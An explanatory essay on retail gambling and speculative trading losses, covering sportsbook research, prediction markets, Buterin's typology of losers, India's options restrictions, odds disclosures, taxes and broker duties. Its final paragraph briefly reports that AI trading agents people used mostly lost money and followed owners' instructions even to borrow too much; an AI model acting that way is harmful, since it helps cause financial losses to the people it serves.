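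*Wagering the Bread Money* links legal betting to a 2.1% fall in a measure of whether households had enough to eat, among working-age adults without a college degree. The fall would be 10.5% if the whole effect were on active bettors. The effect lasted three to five months during football seasons, which makes it less likely that a slower economic change caused it.

The think tank PPI disputes the findings on savings and debt. According to InGame, which covers the gambling industry, PPI argues that legal betting mostly moves money from other kinds of gambling, and that the studies cover the pandemic, when the savings rate rose to nearly 25% and then fell to 2.5%. In surveys, fewer people said they had bought lottery tickets or gone to casinos in 2024 than in 2018. But the pandemic affected every state, so it would distort the comparison only if its effects differed between states that legalised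 betting and those that didn't. The surveys measure how many people gambled in other ways, while Baker and colleagues' records show how much money people spent.

All of this evidence concerns sportsbooks, where the bettor loses to a bookmaker. It probably applies to prediction markets to some extent, since sports account for most of the losses there too. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from $2 billion in early 2025 to nearly $50 billion in June 2026, according to Semafor. In the ecological illustration, people's long-run losses could not exceed the money they brought in, but people who borrow some of that money can lose more than they have.

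### Buterin's three kinds of loser

Informed traders can make money only if someone else loses it, and in February 2026 Vitalik Buterin asked who that should be. MyToken's *Ethereum Co-Founder Warns Prediction Markets Are Sliding into “Corposlop”* lists three groups from his post.

- **Naive traders** bet on plainly bad ideas and expect to win.
- **Buyers of information** set up an automated market maker that they know will lose money, because other people's trades tell them something they want to learn.
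- **Hedgers** accept a small average loss because the bet protects them against a larger one.

Buterin's example of a hedger is someone who owns biotech shares and fears an election result. Suppose the shares will be worth $8,000 if one candidate wins and $12,000 otherwise, with equal chances. The investor spends $2,080 on 4,000 contracts at 52 cents, each paying $1 if that candidate wins, and ends up with $9,920 either way. Paying 2 cents above the fair price costs the investor $80 on average. Under the earlier assumption about wealth, keeping the risk would have been as bad as losing $202, so the investor is better off, and the trader who sells the contracts makes money on average.

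Buterin worries that a platform that relies on naive traders will look for more of them and build, in words quoted by Gizmodo, "a public brand and community that encourages dumb opinions". He thought platforms were drifting towards sports and five-minute cryptocurrency bets because these bring in revenue when the wider cryptocurrency market is weak. According to DL News, he told an interviewer that he himself had made $70,000 on Polymarket in a year by looking for markets in "crazy mode" and betting against them. Finance Magnates' *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin Defends Prediction Markets, Calling Them ‘Healthier’ Than Stocks* reports that he had earlier praised prediction markets because people who make dumb bets lose, which he thought made the odds more truthful than social media.

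The alternatives also have problems. A company that pays for information through a market reveals the answer to its rivals, who can read the price for free, so each company would rather wait for another to pay. Hedgers have to lock up money, which earns no interest on most platforms. If the election in the example is a year away and savings pay 4%, the investor gives up another $83, which doubles the cost of the protection.

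### What limits on trading did in India

India tried the bluntest remedy, restricting the product, when it limited weekly options and small contracts in November 2024. The regulator also made buyers pay for options upfront.

Between July–September 2024 and January–March 2025, the number of people trading index options fell by 27%. The number trading options on single companies, which were not the main target of the rules, fell by 9%. The higher transaction tax of autumn 2024 applied to both, so the larger fall in index options suggests that the rules drove some people out. Patankar and Rath do not draw this conclusion, and they note that the number of traders had already begun to fall.

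The people who stayed traded more, with turnover per person in index options rising by 12% over the same months. Total turnover recovered after an initial fall. Individuals' total losses after costs fell by 18% in the year to March 2026, from ₹1.12 trillion to ₹0.92 trillion, while the average loss per person rose by 2%. A larger minimum contract keeps out people who cannot afford it and makes everyone else place larger bets. Whether the people who left are better off depends on whether they saved the money or bet it elsewhere, and exchange records do not cover that.

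### Telling people their odds

Britain's financial regulator found that 82% of customers lost money on contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements with borrowed money, and later required firms to publish the share of their customers who lose. Such a warning costs little and leaves people free to choose, but the experiments suggest that it has little effect.

Belleza and colleagues gave some of their Brazilian bettors information about the real returns. This lowered the returns the bettors said they expected by 28% to 37%, but cut the share of a windfall they would put into betting by only 2.1 percentage points. One reason may be that the correction was too small. Someone who expected R$1.75 back for each R$1 bet would still expect R$1.10 after lowering that estimate by 37%.

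When Brown and colleagues showed bettors a summary of their past results, their forecasts did not change either. The bettors already had a fair idea of how much they had lost, and expected to do better in the future. Some used an option to set binding limits on their betting, but many who knew they had trouble stopping did not, perhaps because they wanted to remain free to bet more.

Rachana Baid, dean of the Indian regulator's training institute, NISM, makes a similar point about India in *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026). She argues that traders hear that nine in ten people lose and assume it refers to somebody else. Of those who had lost more than ₹1 million in the three years to March 2024, 88% kept trading, the same share as among those who had gained more than ₹1 million. More than 95% of the losers who continued lost again. Baid wants brokers to show customers their own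 total loss, as a share of their capital, at every login, but asks for randomised trials before any of this becomes compulsory. Brown and colleagues' result suggests this may not be enough, though the bettors they studied did not see their total loss at every login.

Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the same habit among motorists, who know how common accidents are but expect them to happen to other people. Suppose that one driver in a hundred will have an accident costing $5,000, and that a seat belt prevents the damage but is a nuisance drivers would pay $10 to avoid. A belt prevents $50 of damage per driver on average, so a law requiring belts makes drivers as a group better off, even if nobody knows who will crash. A cap on new traders' losses has a similar justification, but a weaker one where people enjoy trading, because the cap takes away something they want, which a seat belt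 mostly does not do.

A tax does not require anyone to change their beliefs. Brown and colleagues' tax is 4.97 cents, compared with an actual average of about 2 cents in 2023. It would achieve only about half the gain of a perfectly targeted policy, because it also charges people who understand their odds. They found that a higher tax on parlays would do better. On an exchange, a tax on every trade would also fall on hedgers and market makers, and market makers would pass some of it on through wider spreads.

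### Batches, brokers and personal agents

Matching orders in batches instead of by speed would end the races between fast firms and make shares in large companies somewhat cheaper to trade. Taiwan's experience after it stopped using batches suggests that they may also protect individuals who trade shares in small companies, but make prices somewhat less accurate. Batches would not help someone who pays 10 cents for a contract worth 8 cents, because the price would be the same.

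Duties on brokers could prevent more of the loss. Huang and colleagues' experiment showed that brokers could cut customers' costs by about a third by choosing wholesalers on price, so requiring them to do this would have a measurable benefit. It would help all customers, whether or not their trades are mistakes. Baid also proposes that brokers test whether derivatives suit a new customer and raise trading limits gradually. There is less evidence for this, and brokers would have to turn away business.

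Buterin suggests that each person could run a language model on their own device to hedge their future expenses, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). The model would study their spending and buy a basket of contracts to cover costs such as food, housing and transport. An AI trader selling the contracts would then make money by insuring them. This would require markets in the prices of ordinary goods, with enough money in them to trade at a reasonable cost.

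The agents people have used mostly lost money and followed their owners' instructions, even to borrow too much. An agent that could refuse would be more useful, but a broker that earns money on each trade has little reason to offer one that talks customers out of trading. The simplest useful agent would need no trading skill. It would tell someone about to buy a 10-cent long shot that similar contracts have paid out 8 times in 100. Evidence from Brazil suggests that many buyers would go ahead anyway.
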